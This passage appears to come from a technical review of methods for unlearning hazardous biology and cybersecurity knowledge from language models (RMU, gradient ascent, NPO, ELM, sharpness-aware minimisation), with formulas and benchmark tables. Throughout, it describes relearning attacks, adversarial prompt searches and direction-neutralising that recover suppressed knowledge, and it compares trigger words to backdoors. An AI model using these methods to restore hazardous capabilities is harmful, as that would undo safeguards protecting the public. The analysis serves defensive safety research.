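Li and colleagues supported their claim of robustness with hostile prompts and linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict the correct answer from the model's activations. The probes failed on the RMU model. This result fits the view that RMU scrambles the activations but leaves the knowledge in the weights, because probes read only the activations.

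One of RMU's developers replied to the single-direction finding that the original work was mainly about hosted models that customers can fine-tune, where an adversary cannot access the model's internals to neutralise a direction. The reply is fair, and experiments by Huu-Tien and colleagues partly support it. The RMU model that scored 61.2% on biology after the direction was neutralised scored only 27.4% under an automated search for hostile prompts, slightly below its 28.0% without any attack.

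The same developer was unsure whether RMU should still count as unlearning. A better name might be "circuit breaking", the name of a later method that extends RMU to more kinds of harm by interrupting the model's processing when it is about to produce harmful output. For a hosted model, the name matters less than whether the interruption is reliable. But calling RMU unlearning could lead someone to release a model's weights in the mistaken belief that the hazardous knowledge is gone.

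### Forget-set words in harmless questions

An interruption that depends on recognising hazardous text can also be triggered by harmless text. Huu-Tien and colleagues took MMLU questions and replaced one wrong option with "SARS-CoV-2", a frequent term in the biology forget set. They left the right answer in place, and the new option was usually absurd, as in a question about the facial nerve. The original Zephyr-7B scored slightly higher on the altered questions (59.8%) than on the normal ones (58.4%), probably because the odd option was easy to rule out. The RMU model's score fell from 56.8% to 47.3%.

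They compare this with a backdoor attack, in which someone secretly trains a model to misbehave whenever a trigger word appears. RMU training unintentionally turns words from the forget set into triggers for the random vector. The phrases most typical of the forget-set documents do the most harm. A larger c scrambles hazardous text more thoroughly, but it also makes the model less reliable on harmless text that contains a trigger word.

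Users would meet this problem in ordinary work. Someone asking for help with the budget of a hospital's COVID-19 ward might get a worse answer because the request contains the word "COVID-19". The usual MMLU score would not reveal the problem, since few MMLU questions contain such words.

Huu-Tien and colleagues propose a remedy, Random Noise Augmentation, which adds a small amount of Gaussian noise to the training targets for retain text to protect ordinary knowledge. The target for a retain-text token becomes a₀ + δ, where a₀ is the original activation and δ is new random noise each time.

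| Version of Zephyr-7B | WMDP | MMLU | MMLU with a forget-set word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.4% | 58.4% | 59.8% |
| RMU | 28.2% | 56.8% | 47.3% |
| RMU with weight decay | 28.9% | 57.1% | 49.7% |
| RMU with dropout | 29.5% | 57.1% | 49.4% |
| RMU with random noise on the retain side | 29.8% | 56.9% | 52.3% |

The noise recovers 5.0 of the 12.5 points between RMU and the original model, or 40%. (The text of the paper gives 34.2%, which does not follow from these scores.) Two standard techniques that need almost no extra computation also help. Weight decay, which keeps the weights small, recovers 2.4 points, and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of an activation during training, recovers 2.1. Either one gives almost half of the improvement without the new method. The noise works much better with Adaptive RMU, where it raises accuracy on the altered questions from 43.3% to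 56.6%.

These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because Huu-Tien and colleagues tried ten noise levels and reported the best one for each method. When they replaced the single keyword with phrases of two to sixteen words from the forget set, the noise did little to help RMU and its variants.

It is not obvious why the method should work with RMU at all. For an activation with d numbers and noise of variance ν, the retain loss for one token, averaged over the noise, is

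average of ‖a − (a₀ + δ)‖² = ‖a − a₀‖² + dν

The extra term dν does not depend on the model's weights, so the noise does not change the average gradient and can only make individual training steps more erratic. Erratic steps sometimes lead training to solutions that react less sharply to small changes. Huu-Tien and colleagues appeal to a similar smoothing effect.

The theoretical guarantee is weak. The probability that the noise cancels or reverses the rise in loss from a forget-set word never exceeds one half, however much noise the developer adds. The proof also assumes that the finished model still has random noise in its activations, although the noise is present only during training.

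The noise does not erase more knowledge either. Neutralising the junk direction still raises the biology score of the RMU model with retain-side noise to 58.1%. When Huu-Tien and colleagues fine-tuned models on 5 to 1,000 samples from the forget sets, those trained with the noise relearned hazardous material faster than those unlearned without it. The researchers suggest that a smoother model is easier to train in any direction, including back towards what it had lost. A developer who adds this noise to make a hosted model more reliable would therefore also make its hazardous knowledge easier to recover by fine-tuning if the weights later became public.

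## Reversing the gradient

RepNoise includes a term that raises the loss on harmful text. Gradient ascent uses that term alone, with no noise and no target. It moves the parameters in the direction that makes the forget texts less probable:

θ ← θ + η ∇L_forget(θ)

where η is the learning rate. Ordinary training has a minus sign in the same place, so the hope is that climbing the gradient will undo what descending it achieved. But the model learned from a vast number of other texts at the same time, and climbing from its final weights does not retrace the path that led to them.

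### Why gradient ascent has no stopping point

The loss on a token, −log p, has no upper limit, so training can always raise it further by making the forget text less probable. The loss is 0.7 when the model gives the token a probability of one half and 13.8 when the probability is one in a million. Each further tenfold drop in probability adds 2.3.

The gradient also stays strong as gradient ascent continues. A language model computes a score for each possible token, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. If p is the probability of the correct token, the gradient of the loss with respect to that token's logit is p − 1. Ordinary training moves p toward 1, so the gradient fades, whereas gradient ascent moves p toward 0, so the gradient approaches its maximum size and stays there. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, show with a simple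 classifier that the weights can then drift away at a constant speed.

The result of gradient ascent, known as catastrophic collapse, has been measured on TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors. A model first learns the authors' biographies and then has to forget some of them, so it can be compared with an oracle model that never learned those biographies. When the task was to forget 1% of the authors, gradient ascent brought the model closest to the oracle at the sixth training step and then moved it rapidly away. A developer could stop early, but the best stopping point varied without a clear pattern, and WMDP has no oracle model that could be used to find it.

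Gradient ascent can also make the correct answer less likely than it would be if the model were guessing. A model that does not know whether the World Health Organization began in 1948 or 1949 should give each year a probability of about one half. If training pushes the probability of 1948, the correct year, towards zero, the model reliably answers 1949, and anyone who knows how it was trained can infer that the answer is 1948. By Deeb and Roger's definition, the information is still in the weights.

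A high loss does not guarantee that harmful answers stop. Yao, Xu and Liu (2023), in *Large Language Model Unlearning*, applied gradient ascent to harmful answers in OPT-1.3B, a small model from Meta. After about 200 batches, the loss on the forget set had passed 60, yet the model still answered harmful questions. It stopped only after about 1,000 batches, when its answers to them were only whitespace. This probably took so long because the loss covers only the exact wording of the forget answers, and a harmful answer can be worded in many other ways. The longer training also made the model answer ordinary questions with nonsense.

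### What a retain term repairs

Gradient difference adds the ordinary training loss on the retain set:

total loss = −L_forget + λ × L_retain

Once the model starts to lose general abilities, L_retain rises and its gradient pulls the weights back. But the forget term is still unbounded, so a large enough rise in the forget loss can offset any rise in the retain loss. Suppose λ = 5, and training raises the forget loss from 3 to 30 and the retain loss from 2 to 4. The total loss falls from 7 to −10, an improvement under this objective, even though perplexity on the retain set has risen from about 7 to 55. In an experiment with a small classifier, Zhang and colleagues found that predictions on retained data kept moving away from those of a retrained model even with the retain term.

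Yao and colleagues got poor results with the ordinary training loss as the retain term. They got better results by penalising the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and new models' predictions on normal text. With this penalty, gradient ascent cut OPT-1.3B's rate of harmful answers from 47% to 1% on forget-set prompts and from 53% to 3% on new ones. An automatic grader rated the model's answers to normal questions almost as highly as before. But its output on harmful prompts was still mostly whitespace or nonsense, and the share of distinct tokens fell from 79% to 12%. The retain term protects the model's behaviour on text that resembles the retain set, but doesn't train it to write anything sensible about the forgotten subject.

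The choice of retain set matters for the same reason. If the forget set contains questions and answers but the retain set contains prose, the model can learn to produce nonsense whenever a prompt looks like a question. Yao and colleagues therefore recommend using the same format for both.

### How NPO slows the ascent

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) changes the forget loss itself. It adapts a method that trains models on pairs of better and worse answers. NPO has no better answers and treats every forget text as a worse one. For a text y that follows a prompt x, let r be the probability that the current model gives to y, divided by the probability that the frozen original model gives to it. The loss is

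L_NPO = (2/β) × average of log(1 + r^β)

and its gradient equals that of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight:

w = 2r^β / (1 + r^β)

At the start r = 1 and w = 1, so NPO begins exactly like gradient ascent. With β = 1, the weight falls to 0.18 once the text is a tenth as probable as it was, and to 0.002 at a thousandth. Training therefore acts mainly on texts the model has not yet forgotten. A smaller β delays the drop in weight. At β = 0.05, a typical setting for WMDP, the weight reaches 0.18 only when the text has become 10²⁰ times less probable. In a passage of 200 tokens, each token has by then lost about a fifth of its probability on average. As β approaches zero, the weight stays near 1 and NPO approaches gradient ascent.

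Zhang and colleagues prove that in logistic regression, if the forget examples have little in common, gradient ascent moves the weights a distance proportional to the number of steps, while with NPO the distance grows only logarithmically. The NPO loss cannot go below zero, but it reaches zero only when the forget text has a probability of zero, so NPO, like gradient ascent, has no natural end point. The loss measures how far the model has moved from the original model, so a low loss does not establish that the model writes as an ignorant one would.

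This was often good enough on TOFU. When the task was to forget 10% of the authors, only NPO with a retain term both kept most of the model's utility and gave fluent but wrong answers that a statistical test could not distinguish from the oracle's. The retain term also improved the forgetting, up to a point, perhaps because it preserved the form of an answer while NPO removed the facts.

Hazardous knowledge from pretraining has proved harder to remove. Fan, Wang and colleagues applied NPO to Llama-3-8B-Instruct with WMDP's biology texts in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, a benchmark study due at a conference in February 2027. When asked a question about virus synthesis, the unlearned model repeated a meaningless string. NPO had also pushed the logits of all four answer letters down to similarly low values, so the model's wrong choices came from a general suppression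 of the options. The model still scored fairly high on multiple-choice tests of general ability, but it did much worse at following instructions and solving mathematics problems in free text.

### A uniform output as the target

Entropy maximisation gives the model a definite end point. On forget text it trains the model towards the uniform distribution u over the vocabulary:

loss = KL(p ‖ u) = log V − H(p)

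V is the size of the vocabulary and H(p) is the entropy of the model's predictions, which is highest when they are uniform. The loss then reaches its minimum of zero, so its gradient vanishes. With Zephyr-7B's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the loss on the actual next token would be log 32,000, or about 10.4, at that point, while gradient ascent would continue to raise it further.

A uniform target specifies the model's output, as ELM's target does, but a model that lacked the knowledge would not produce uniform output. Someone who knows no virology can still guess that "the virus enters the" will continue with "body" or "cell" rather than "Tuesday". A uniform target makes all three equally probable, so on forget text the model has to stop using grammar and common sense as well as virology. As with RMU, the model also has to recognise the subject to do this only on forget text.

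A toy problem provides some evidence that the difference matters. Zhang and colleagues trained a small classifier and replaced the labels of 200 forget examples with coin flips, which amounts to a uniform target when there are two possible answers. Every other method they tried, including gradient ascent, came very close within 1,200 steps to the predictions of a model retrained without those examples. The coin-flip target never came as close. The retrained model still applies a rule to examples it hasn't seen, and that rule doesn't always give the two answers equal probability.

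Yao and colleagues added a loss that trains the model to answer each harmful prompt with unrelated answers from normal data, so that it responds in ordinary language but ignores the question. In OPT-1.3B, this raised the share of distinct tokens in the output from 12% to 83%, and 6% of answers were harmful. In Llama 2 (7B), the share of distinct tokens fell from 95% to 24%, so training on random fluent answers does not reliably prevent nonsensical output.

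### Chosen and random perturbations during training

None of these losses takes account of what an attacker may do later. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, added a simulated attack to the training. A relearning attack changes the unlearned weights by some amount δ. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks for the most damaging small change and trains the model to stay unlearned in spite of it:

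minimise over θ: [ maximum of L_forget(θ + δ) over all δ no longer than ρ ] + λ × L_retain(θ)

L_forget is now the NPO loss, which is low when the model has forgotten, so the most damaging change is the one that raises it fastest. To a first approximation this is a step of length ρ along its gradient:

δ = ρ × ∇L_forget / ‖∇L_forget‖

At each training step, SAM computes this δ, calculates the forget gradient at θ + δ, and uses that gradient to update θ. For small ρ, this roughly amounts to adding ρ‖∇L_forget‖ to the loss, which favours weights near which the forget loss is flat. An attacker who starts from such weights gains little from their first few steps.

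Randomised smoothing replaces the worst change with random ones and minimises the average of L_forget(θ + δ) over δ ~ N(0, σ²I), which Fan and colleagues estimated from three random draws. By the curvature formula for weight noise, the noise adds about (σ²/2) × tr(H_forget) to the loss, so the method penalises the sum of the curvature over all directions.

They also tested three other smoothers. A gradient penalty adds the term ρ‖∇L_forget‖ explicitly. Curvature regularisation penalises how much the gradient changes after a small step along it, and weight averaging takes the mean of weights saved at different points in training.

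Fan and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B for 125 steps to unlearn WMDP's biology texts and then attacked each resulting model with 20, 40 or 60 samples from the forget set. Each attack ran for one epoch (a complete pass through the samples), except for two attacks with 20 samples, which ran for two and three epochs. They averaged the results over five random selections of samples. The table gives accuracy in per cent, converted from their "unlearning effectiveness" (one minus accuracy).

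| Method | MMLU | WMDP biology, no attack | 20 samples | 40 samples | 60 samples | 20 samples, 2 epochs | 20 samples, 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 44 | 26 | 43 | 61 | 63 | 60 | 63 |
| NPO with SAM | 42 | 26 | 30 | 50 | 55 | 37 | 41 |
| NPO with randomised smoothing | 41 | 26 | 35 | 50 | 59 | 54 | 58 |
| NPO with curvature regularisation | 43 | 25 | 38 | 56 | 57 | 41 | 48 |
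| NPO with gradient penalty | 45 | 27 | 39 | 56 | 57 | 42 | 57 |
| NPO with weight averaging | 46 | 26 | 31 | 55 | 60 | 39 | 57 |

All five smoothers slowed relearning, and SAM was best or joint best against every attack. Randomised smoothing, which adds random noise, did as well as SAM when the attack used 40 samples, but it was the weakest smoother when the attack repeated the same 20 samples. Assuming the original model scored 64.5%, as Huu-Tien and colleagues measured, three epochs on 20 samples gave a recovery fraction of 96% for plain NPO, 83% with randomised smoothing and 39% with SAM.

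SAM's advantage shrinks with more data. Even a very small attack of 60 samples gave a recovery fraction of 75% with SAM, compared with 86% with randomised smoothing. SAM seems to make the knowledge slower to recover without removing it. Utility was also poor. Zephyr-7B scores about 58% on MMLU before unlearning, and every model in the table had lost at least 12 points.

SAM also helped gradient difference but did little for RMU, whose score after 60 samples was 60% with SAM and 64% without it. Fan and colleagues attribute this to RMU changing only three layers, while an attacker can change all 32.

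### What this comparison says about noise

In high dimensions, a random perturbation usually has only a tiny component along any particular direction. Zephyr-7B has about seven billion parameters, so a random vector typically has only about 1/84,000 of its length along the gradient that an attacker would follow. SAM puts the whole perturbation along that gradient. This is a good reason to expect chosen perturbations to work better than random ones, and they did in most of the attacks.

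The comparison does not test noise as an unlearning method. Both versions use NPO to unlearn, and the noise in randomised smoothing affects only the gradient at each training step, so the finished model contains no added noise. The comparison also included neither a model with weight noise alone nor a noise control matched for damage.

The two perturbations may also have differed in size. Fan and colleagues searched the same range of settings for both, from 0.001 to 0.1. In SAM, the setting is the length of the entire perturbation. If in randomised smoothing it is the standard deviation of each random number, the random perturbation would be about 84,000 times as long at the same setting. Three draws per step also give only a rough estimate of an average over seven billion directions, and more draws might have helped.

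The effect of noise on relearning also depends on where it is added. The noise that Huu-Tien and colleagues added on the retain side made relearning faster, whereas randomised smoothing, which flattens the forget loss, made it slower.

For a hosted model, random noise seemed to work as well as SAM. An automated search for hostile prompts recovered much of the knowledge from the model trained with plain NPO, but none from the models trained with NPO plus either SAM or randomised smoothing.

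### Later tests of SAM

The benchmark study by Fan, Wang and colleagues supports the result on a second model. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SAM made NPO more resistant to 100 steps of fine-tuning on the forget set, to fine-tuning on unrelated tasks and to hostile prompts. The two studies share some researchers, so this is not an independent replication. None of the free-text answers from the model with SAM contained the correct fact, but this is weak evidence of erasure because this family of methods often produces malformed text.

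*Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (Yan, Liu and Jiang, 2025) reports a smaller benefit from SAM in making a model forget the Harry Potter books. After 100 relearning steps, the model trained with SAM scored lower than the one trained with plain NPO on reproducing the text (15.6 against 20.6) but slightly higher on questions about the books (35.4 against 34.1). After 50 steps, the SAM model scored 8.7 on retained knowledge, against 32.6 for plain NPO, so general damage could explain some of its early resistance to relearning. SAM also increased the time per training step from 6.5 to 11.1 seconds.

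Yan and colleagues' tests with hostile prompts were also less favourable to SAM. When they unlearned WMDP's biology material from Llama 2 (7B), attacks spread over several turns drew harmful output from the SAM model 24.1% of the time, compared with 21.9% for plain NPO and 24.2% for the original model. They were promoting a rival method, but their figures suggest that SAM's protection depends on the model and the attack.

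Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer an explanation for why such gains might not last. They split the activations of Llama-3.1-8B into directions, ordered by how much the activations vary along each one. Gradient ascent mostly changed the few directions with the largest variance, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of the change there. In a simplified linear model, the share of the change that an attack of T steps reverses in direction k is about

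1 − exp(−c σ_k² T)

where σ_k² is the variance along that direction and c is a constant. An attack long enough to reverse 95% of the change in one direction would reverse only about 3% in a direction with a hundredth of the variance. Xiao and colleagues say that SAM, like plain unlearning, acts mainly on the directions that are easy to reverse. Their own remedy, which confines the unlearning loss to the low-variance directions, gives this explanation only partial support. Added to RMU on cybersecurity questions, it lowered accuracy after relearning from 54.6% to just 53.9%, and it helped much more in combination with another technique that filters the gradients.

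Yan and colleagues, Xiao and colleagues, and the twelve-method benchmark did not include randomised smoothing, so the evidence that chosen perturbations beat random ones on WMDP comes from one study of one model.

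## Training towards the output of a model that does not know

ELM is designed to keep the grammar and common sense that a uniform target destroys, by taking its target from the model itself. Gandikota and colleagues compare the original model's predictions after a description of an expert and after a description of a novice, then train the model to favour the words that are more likely after the novice description.

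### Deriving the target from Bayes' rule

A language model can estimate how probable a continuation X is after a description c, such as "You are an expert in bioweapons". Bayes' rule reverses this and gives the probability that the description was c, given the continuation:

P(c | X) = P(X | c) × P(c) / P(X)

The model can therefore act as a classifier that estimates whether a text reads more like an expert's or a novice's. Let c₋ be the description of the expert and c₊ the description of the novice. ELM multiplies the original probability of each continuation by a factor that grows with the evidence for the novice:

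target(X) ∝ P(X) × ( P(c₊ | X) / P(c₋ | X) )^η

The exponent η sets the strength of the change. Substituting Bayes' rule cancels P(X) inside the ratio. The remaining factor P(c₊)/P(c₋) is the same for every X, so it disappears when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. This leaves only quantities that the original model can compute:

target(X) ∝ P(X) × ( P(X | c₊) / P(X | c₋) )^η

In training, X is the next token of a forget-set text. A frozen copy of the original model reads the text on its own, then with the expert description in front, then with the novice description in front. In logarithms, the three predictions combine as

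log target = log p + η × (log p_novice − log p_expert) + constant

If the ratio between two tokens' probabilities is the same under both descriptions, the target keeps their original ratio. This should protect grammar and common sense.

The derivation holds for whole continuations, but ELM applies the formula one token at a time. The results can differ because the token-by-token version doesn't account for later tokens, and a harmless word can begin a sentence that only an expert could finish.

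The developer also chooses the descriptions. Gandikota and colleagues suggest either "novice in bioweapons" or "expert in biology" for c₊, and these describe quite different people. An expert in biology would know the answers to many of WMDP's virology questions.

### From a novice to a caricature

Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, and token 1 is the word an expert is most likely to use. The numbers in this example are invented.

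| Distribution | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| With the novice description | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| With the expert description | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Target at η = 1 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Target at η = 5 | 0.0003 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| Target at η = 500 | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 1 |

The ratios of novice to expert are 0.57, 1.6 and 4. At η = 1, multiplying them by the original probabilities gives 0.34, 0.48 and 0.40, and dividing by the total of 1.22 gives the target. Even this mild target overshoots the novice's distribution, giving token 1 a probability of 0.28 compared with the novice's 0.40. At η = 1, the target would equal the novice's distribution only if the original model, without any description, predicted exactly what the expert would.

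Gandikota and colleagues use η = 500. In the formula as printed, this gives token 2 a probability below 10⁻¹⁹⁸ and token 3 nearly all the rest. The original probabilities hardly affect the target at this setting, because the ratios outweigh them. If one token's ratio is 1% higher than another's, the target multiplies the odds between them by about 145. The protection for grammar and common sense therefore fails unless the two descriptions give almost exactly the same predictions.

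A real vocabulary makes this worse, because the largest ratio may belong to a token that nobody would use. Suppose a fourth token has a probability of one in ten million in the original model, one in a million after the novice description and one in a hundred million after the expert description, so its ratio is 100. At η = 1 its target probability stays below one in 100,000, but at η = 500 it takes almost all the probability from token 3.

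The target at this setting therefore exaggerates a novice's output by always picking the token that best separates a novice from an expert, however implausible that token is. If token 1 is the right answer to a question, a model that matched this target would choose it far less often than an ignorant person would. Gradient ascent has a similar effect when it pushes the probability of a correct date below the level of guessing.

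The trained models may be less extreme than this. The printed formula does not limit the effect of η or exclude implausible tokens, but an implementation could do either, which would make the targets softer. Printing the targets that the public code produces for a few forget-set texts would show whether it does. A model may also end up far from its target because the training is short, changes few parameters and includes other losses.

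Still, the strength η seems to matter. When Gandikota and colleagues lowered it, ELM erased less and did less damage to general benchmark scores. A target closer to a real novice's output would have been easier to justify, but it apparently didn't remove enough knowledge.

ELM adapts the idea from ESD, an earlier method for image generators by the same researchers. *Concept Unlearning by Modeling Key Steps of Diffusion Process* (2025) describes the same kind of implicit classifier, formed from the difference between an image model's predictions with and without a concept. Following ESD, it sets the strength of the push away from the concept to 1, which is much smaller than the corresponding setting in ELM. The two scales are not directly comparable, since one applies to predicted noise in an image and the other to token probabilities.

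### What each loss does

ELM's total loss has three weighted parts:

total loss = λ₁ × erase loss + λ₂ × retain loss + λ₃ × fluency loss

The erase loss is the cross-entropy between the target and the predictions of the model in training, averaged over the forget set:

erase loss = average of −Σ target(x) × log p_new(x)

The sum runs over every token x in the vocabulary. The model in training is given the text without either description, so it has to learn to match the target by default. The gradient with respect to each token's logit is p_new − target. For token 1 in the example, the gradient starts at 0.60 − 0.28 = 0.32 when η = 1. It falls to zero when the model matches the target, so training on the erase loss has an end point, unlike gradient ascent.

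The forget set consisted of 5,000 texts of at most 700 characters each for biology and 1,000 for cybersecurity. The WMDP scores dropped suddenly about halfway through training and then declined slowly, and biology took longer than cybersecurity.

The retain loss is also a cross-entropy, but its target is the original model's prediction on retain-set text. As with RMU, it has no effect until the model starts to drift from the original. The retain set can also come from a neighbouring field that the developer wants to protect.

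These two losses don't ensure that the model answers fluently. The erase loss trains the model to predict the next token of a scientific paper, but when the model answers a question, it has to continue from its own previous words. If its first few words are odd, the rest of the answer may become incoherent. When Gandikota and colleagues removed the fluency loss for Zephyr-7B, reverse perplexity rose from 11.0 to 29.8.

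The fluency loss uses text that the original model writes under ELM's formula. ELM takes a prompt from the forget set and adds a sentence saying that the concept is harmful and proposing a more enjoyable topic. The original model then continues the text, with the formula steering each token towards the novice. ELM trains the new model on the whole sequence but counts the loss only on the generated tokens, so the new model does not learn to write the hazardous prompt.

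The fluency loss weakens the erasure. In a test on Llama-3-8B, the base version of Meta's chat model, raising λ₃ from 0 to 1 cut reverse perplexity from 22.3 to 7.9 but raised accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 28% to 37%. Raising λ₃ further made the text less predictable again.

The added sentence also conflicts with the stated aim of Gandikota and colleagues, who describe the ideal as a model that never encountered the concept in pretraining. Such a model would have no reason to recognise a question about a particular virus as dangerous and change the subject. ELM's answer to a question about making influenza more virulent does change the subject, with a request for a topic that is "fun, exciting, non-sciencey". Gandikota and colleagues say that developers can change this behaviour by rewording the added sentence, so it is not essential to the method. As tested, though, ELM trains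 the model partly to avoid a subject it still recognises.

### A small change to a few early layers

ELM changes a model through a low-rank adapter, which corrects a weight matrix by adding the product of two thin matrices. The rank is the width of those thin matrices. In Zephyr-7B, Gandikota and colleagues use a rank of 4 and change only layers 4 to 7. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the correction has 32,768 adjustable numbers, compared with about 16.8 million in the full matrix. Adapting every weight matrix in four layers this way takes about 1.3 million numbers, or roughly 0.02% of the model's parameters. That count matches the 5.0 MB size of the released file.

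ELM changes early layers because previous research had located much of a model's factual knowledge in the early and middle layers, and ELM's developers found in trials that changes there erased more than changes to later layers. RMU changes nearly the same part of Zephyr-7B, but ELM's losses compare the model's final predictions, after the later layers have processed the altered activations.

The choice of rank made no clear difference to the result, so Gandikota and colleagues kept it small, but having some limit on the rank mattered a great deal. With the low-rank version, Zephyr-7B's MMLU score fell from 58.5% to 56.6% and its MT-Bench score from 7.3 to 7.1. When they trained the same layers without a limit, the scores fell to 45.2% and 3.4. Both versions used the same formula for the target, so the target alone does not explain why ELM does so little damage to other knowledge. The adapter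 limits how far the effects of training spread, and it might do the same for a method with a different target.

### Why larger models stayed fluent

Gandikota and colleagues also trained two larger models without the fluency loss. Qwen2.5-32B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, had a reverse perplexity of 5.1 without it and 4.8 with it. Llama-3-70B had 4.3 without it and 4.8 with it. The forgetting scores barely changed either. They conclude that the additional training is for smaller models, which the erase loss alone does not keep fluent.

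One possible reason is that a larger model is better at imitating a novice. The differences between its two sets of predictions would then depend less on incidental wording and more on the subject, so the target would be closer to readable text. Another is that a larger model has more layers after the edited ones, and these may be able to turn unusual activations back into normal sentences. Nobody has distinguished between these explanations, and because only two models were compared, the pattern could also be due to differences in their training.

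If the larger models write good prose without the fluency loss, they probably haven't learned the extreme target that the printed formula gives at η = 500. Someone would have to read their answers to confirm that the prose is good.

### What would make an objective principled

At NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference, Gandikota and colleagues presented ELM as "a principled approach" that uses the model's ability to evaluate its own knowledge. The case for calling it principled is that its formula defines success as a particular behaviour, the prediction that the unlearned model should make for any hazardous text. Anyone with the original model can measure how far the unlearned model is from that prediction. Neither RMU's random vector nor gradient ascent gives such a prediction.

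There is some evidence that the content of the target matters. When Gandikota and colleagues replaced the erase target with random vectors, training removed much of the model's cybersecurity knowledge but little of its biology knowledge.

Other unlearning methods also train towards a behavioural target. *OpenUnlearning* (2025), a shared framework for testing such methods, includes three that specify what the model should say. Two train it to answer "I don't know", and the third, AltPO, trains it to prefer plausible alternative facts it generated itself. WhoIsHarryPotter, an earlier method for making a model forget the novels, is closer still to ELM. It trains a second model further on the books, then uses that model's predictions to identify what the unlearned model should avoid. ELM replaces this second model with a sentence describing an expert, which requires much less computation.

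A principled method can also use noise. Certified unlearning adds random numbers to the weights, yet its success condition is stricter than ELM's because it covers everything an attacker could do with the finished model. ELM doesn't guarantee that training will reach its target, or that a model that reaches it will have lost the knowledge. "Principled" is therefore too broad a word for what distinguishes ELM, which is that it derives a separate target for each token from the model's own predictions of how someone without the knowledge would write.

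That idea may be wrong, because a description such as "novice in bioweapons" makes the model imitate the kind of text that follows such descriptions in its training data, which may differ from an expert's text in tone as much as in knowledge. ELM's sample answers show signs of this. When asked about a tool for testing computer security, the unlearned Zephyr-7B produces a rambling, blog-like answer that describes its writer as "a total rubbish coder". Another answer, about a virus linked to cancer, includes speculation about what "the novice writer" knows. The model seems to have learned a novice's persona from the prompt, along with some of the novice's ignorance.

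Errors in the comparison also carry over into the target. If the model gives a hazardous fact a probability of 0.65 after both descriptions, the ratio is 1 and the formula does not specifically suppress the fact. If the descriptions change the probability of a harmless technical term, ELM suppresses that term as well. Gandikota and colleagues acknowledge limitations that are consistent with these errors. They report that MMLU scores fell noticeably on harmless subjects close to the erased one, and that some fluent answers were meaningless or irrelevant. They also leave open whether ELM can separate a concept from others closely connected to it, and warn that their tests may miss some effects on the model.

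A more basic objection is that behaviour doesn't determine the weights. Two models can make the same predictions on every forget-set text even though only one has lost the information, and ELM's losses would be the same for both. Gandikota and colleagues' own definition of innocence requires the knowledge to be absent even when someone examines the model's internal states, but none of the three losses measures those states. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* instead requires the information to be gone from the weights, and argues that this condition can cover skills as well as facts, since writing Python code, for example, depends on knowing Python's syntax. Matching a good behavioural target might be enough for a hosted model, but not for one whose weights are published.

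ELM also depends heavily on settings that do not come from Bayes' rule, including η, the weights of the three losses, the rank and the choice of layers. *CRISP* (2025), which proposes a rival method, searched for the best ELM settings on two other models, trying values of η from 500 to 10,000.

| Model | Subject | η | Erase weight | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Cybersecurity | 1,500 | 1 | 4 |
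| Gemma-2-2B | Biology | 2,000 | 1 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Cybersecurity | 10,000 | 1 | 16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Biology | 800 | 2 | 4 |

The value of 10,000 is the largest in the search range, so a larger one might have done better. These differences are hard to interpret because once the printed formula gives one token nearly all the probability, raising η further changes almost nothing. Either η has a weaker effect in the code than in the formula, or some of the chosen values reflect chance in the search.

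Other groups have moved further from the original settings. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) used a rank of 64 and gave the erase loss six times the weight of the retain loss. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) also used a rank of 64 and tried erase weights from 0.1 to 5 and retain weights from 0.1 to 10. Even the adapter released for Llama 3 is 320 MB, 64 times the size of the one for Zephyr-7B, which suggests that it has a much higher rank, covers many more layers, or both.

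Every method in this field needs tuning. ELM's derivation fixes only the form of the target, so developers choose the strength by watching benchmark scores. They tune RMU the same way, and its constant c and choice of layer are no less arbitrary. When two methods score differently on WMDP, part of the gap may therefore come from how thoroughly developers searched for each method's settings.

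## How the methods compare before and after attempts to recover the knowledge

Gandikota and colleagues compared ELM with RMU and RepNoise, two methods that randomise activations. How well each method is tuned can decide such a comparison, so results from other groups are an important check. Most of these tests also didn't include an attempt to recover the knowledge, so they can't show whether it was removed or only suppressed.

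### The tests by ELM's developers

The table gives benchmark scores in per cent, except for MT-Bench, which is out of 10. A lower reverse perplexity means more predictable text.

| Model | Method | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench | Reverse perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | Original | 64.4 | 44.3 | 58.5 | 7.3 | 6.0 |
| | ELM | 29.7 | 27.2 | 56.6 | 7.1 | 10.9 |
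| | RMU | 30.5 | 27.3 | 57.5 | 7.2 | 24.8 |
| | RepNoise | 29.7 | 37.7 | 53.3 | 6.6 | 25.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | Original | 71.2 | 45.3 | 62.1 | 5.6 | 9.1 |
| | ELM | 33.3 | 26.6 | 57.2 | 4.8 | 4.5 |
| | RMU | 49.4 | 37.0 | 40.1 | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| | RepNoise | 54.7 | 43.6 | 54.2 | 5.5 | 4.9 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Original | 71.3 | 46.7 | 63.7 | 7.8 | 3.6 |
| | ELM | 32.2 | 27.2 | 61.6 | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| | RMU | 46.2 | 31.9 | 56.5 | 7.4 | 3.0 |
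| | RepNoise | 59.9 | 44.1 | 60.1 | 6.7 | 3.5 |

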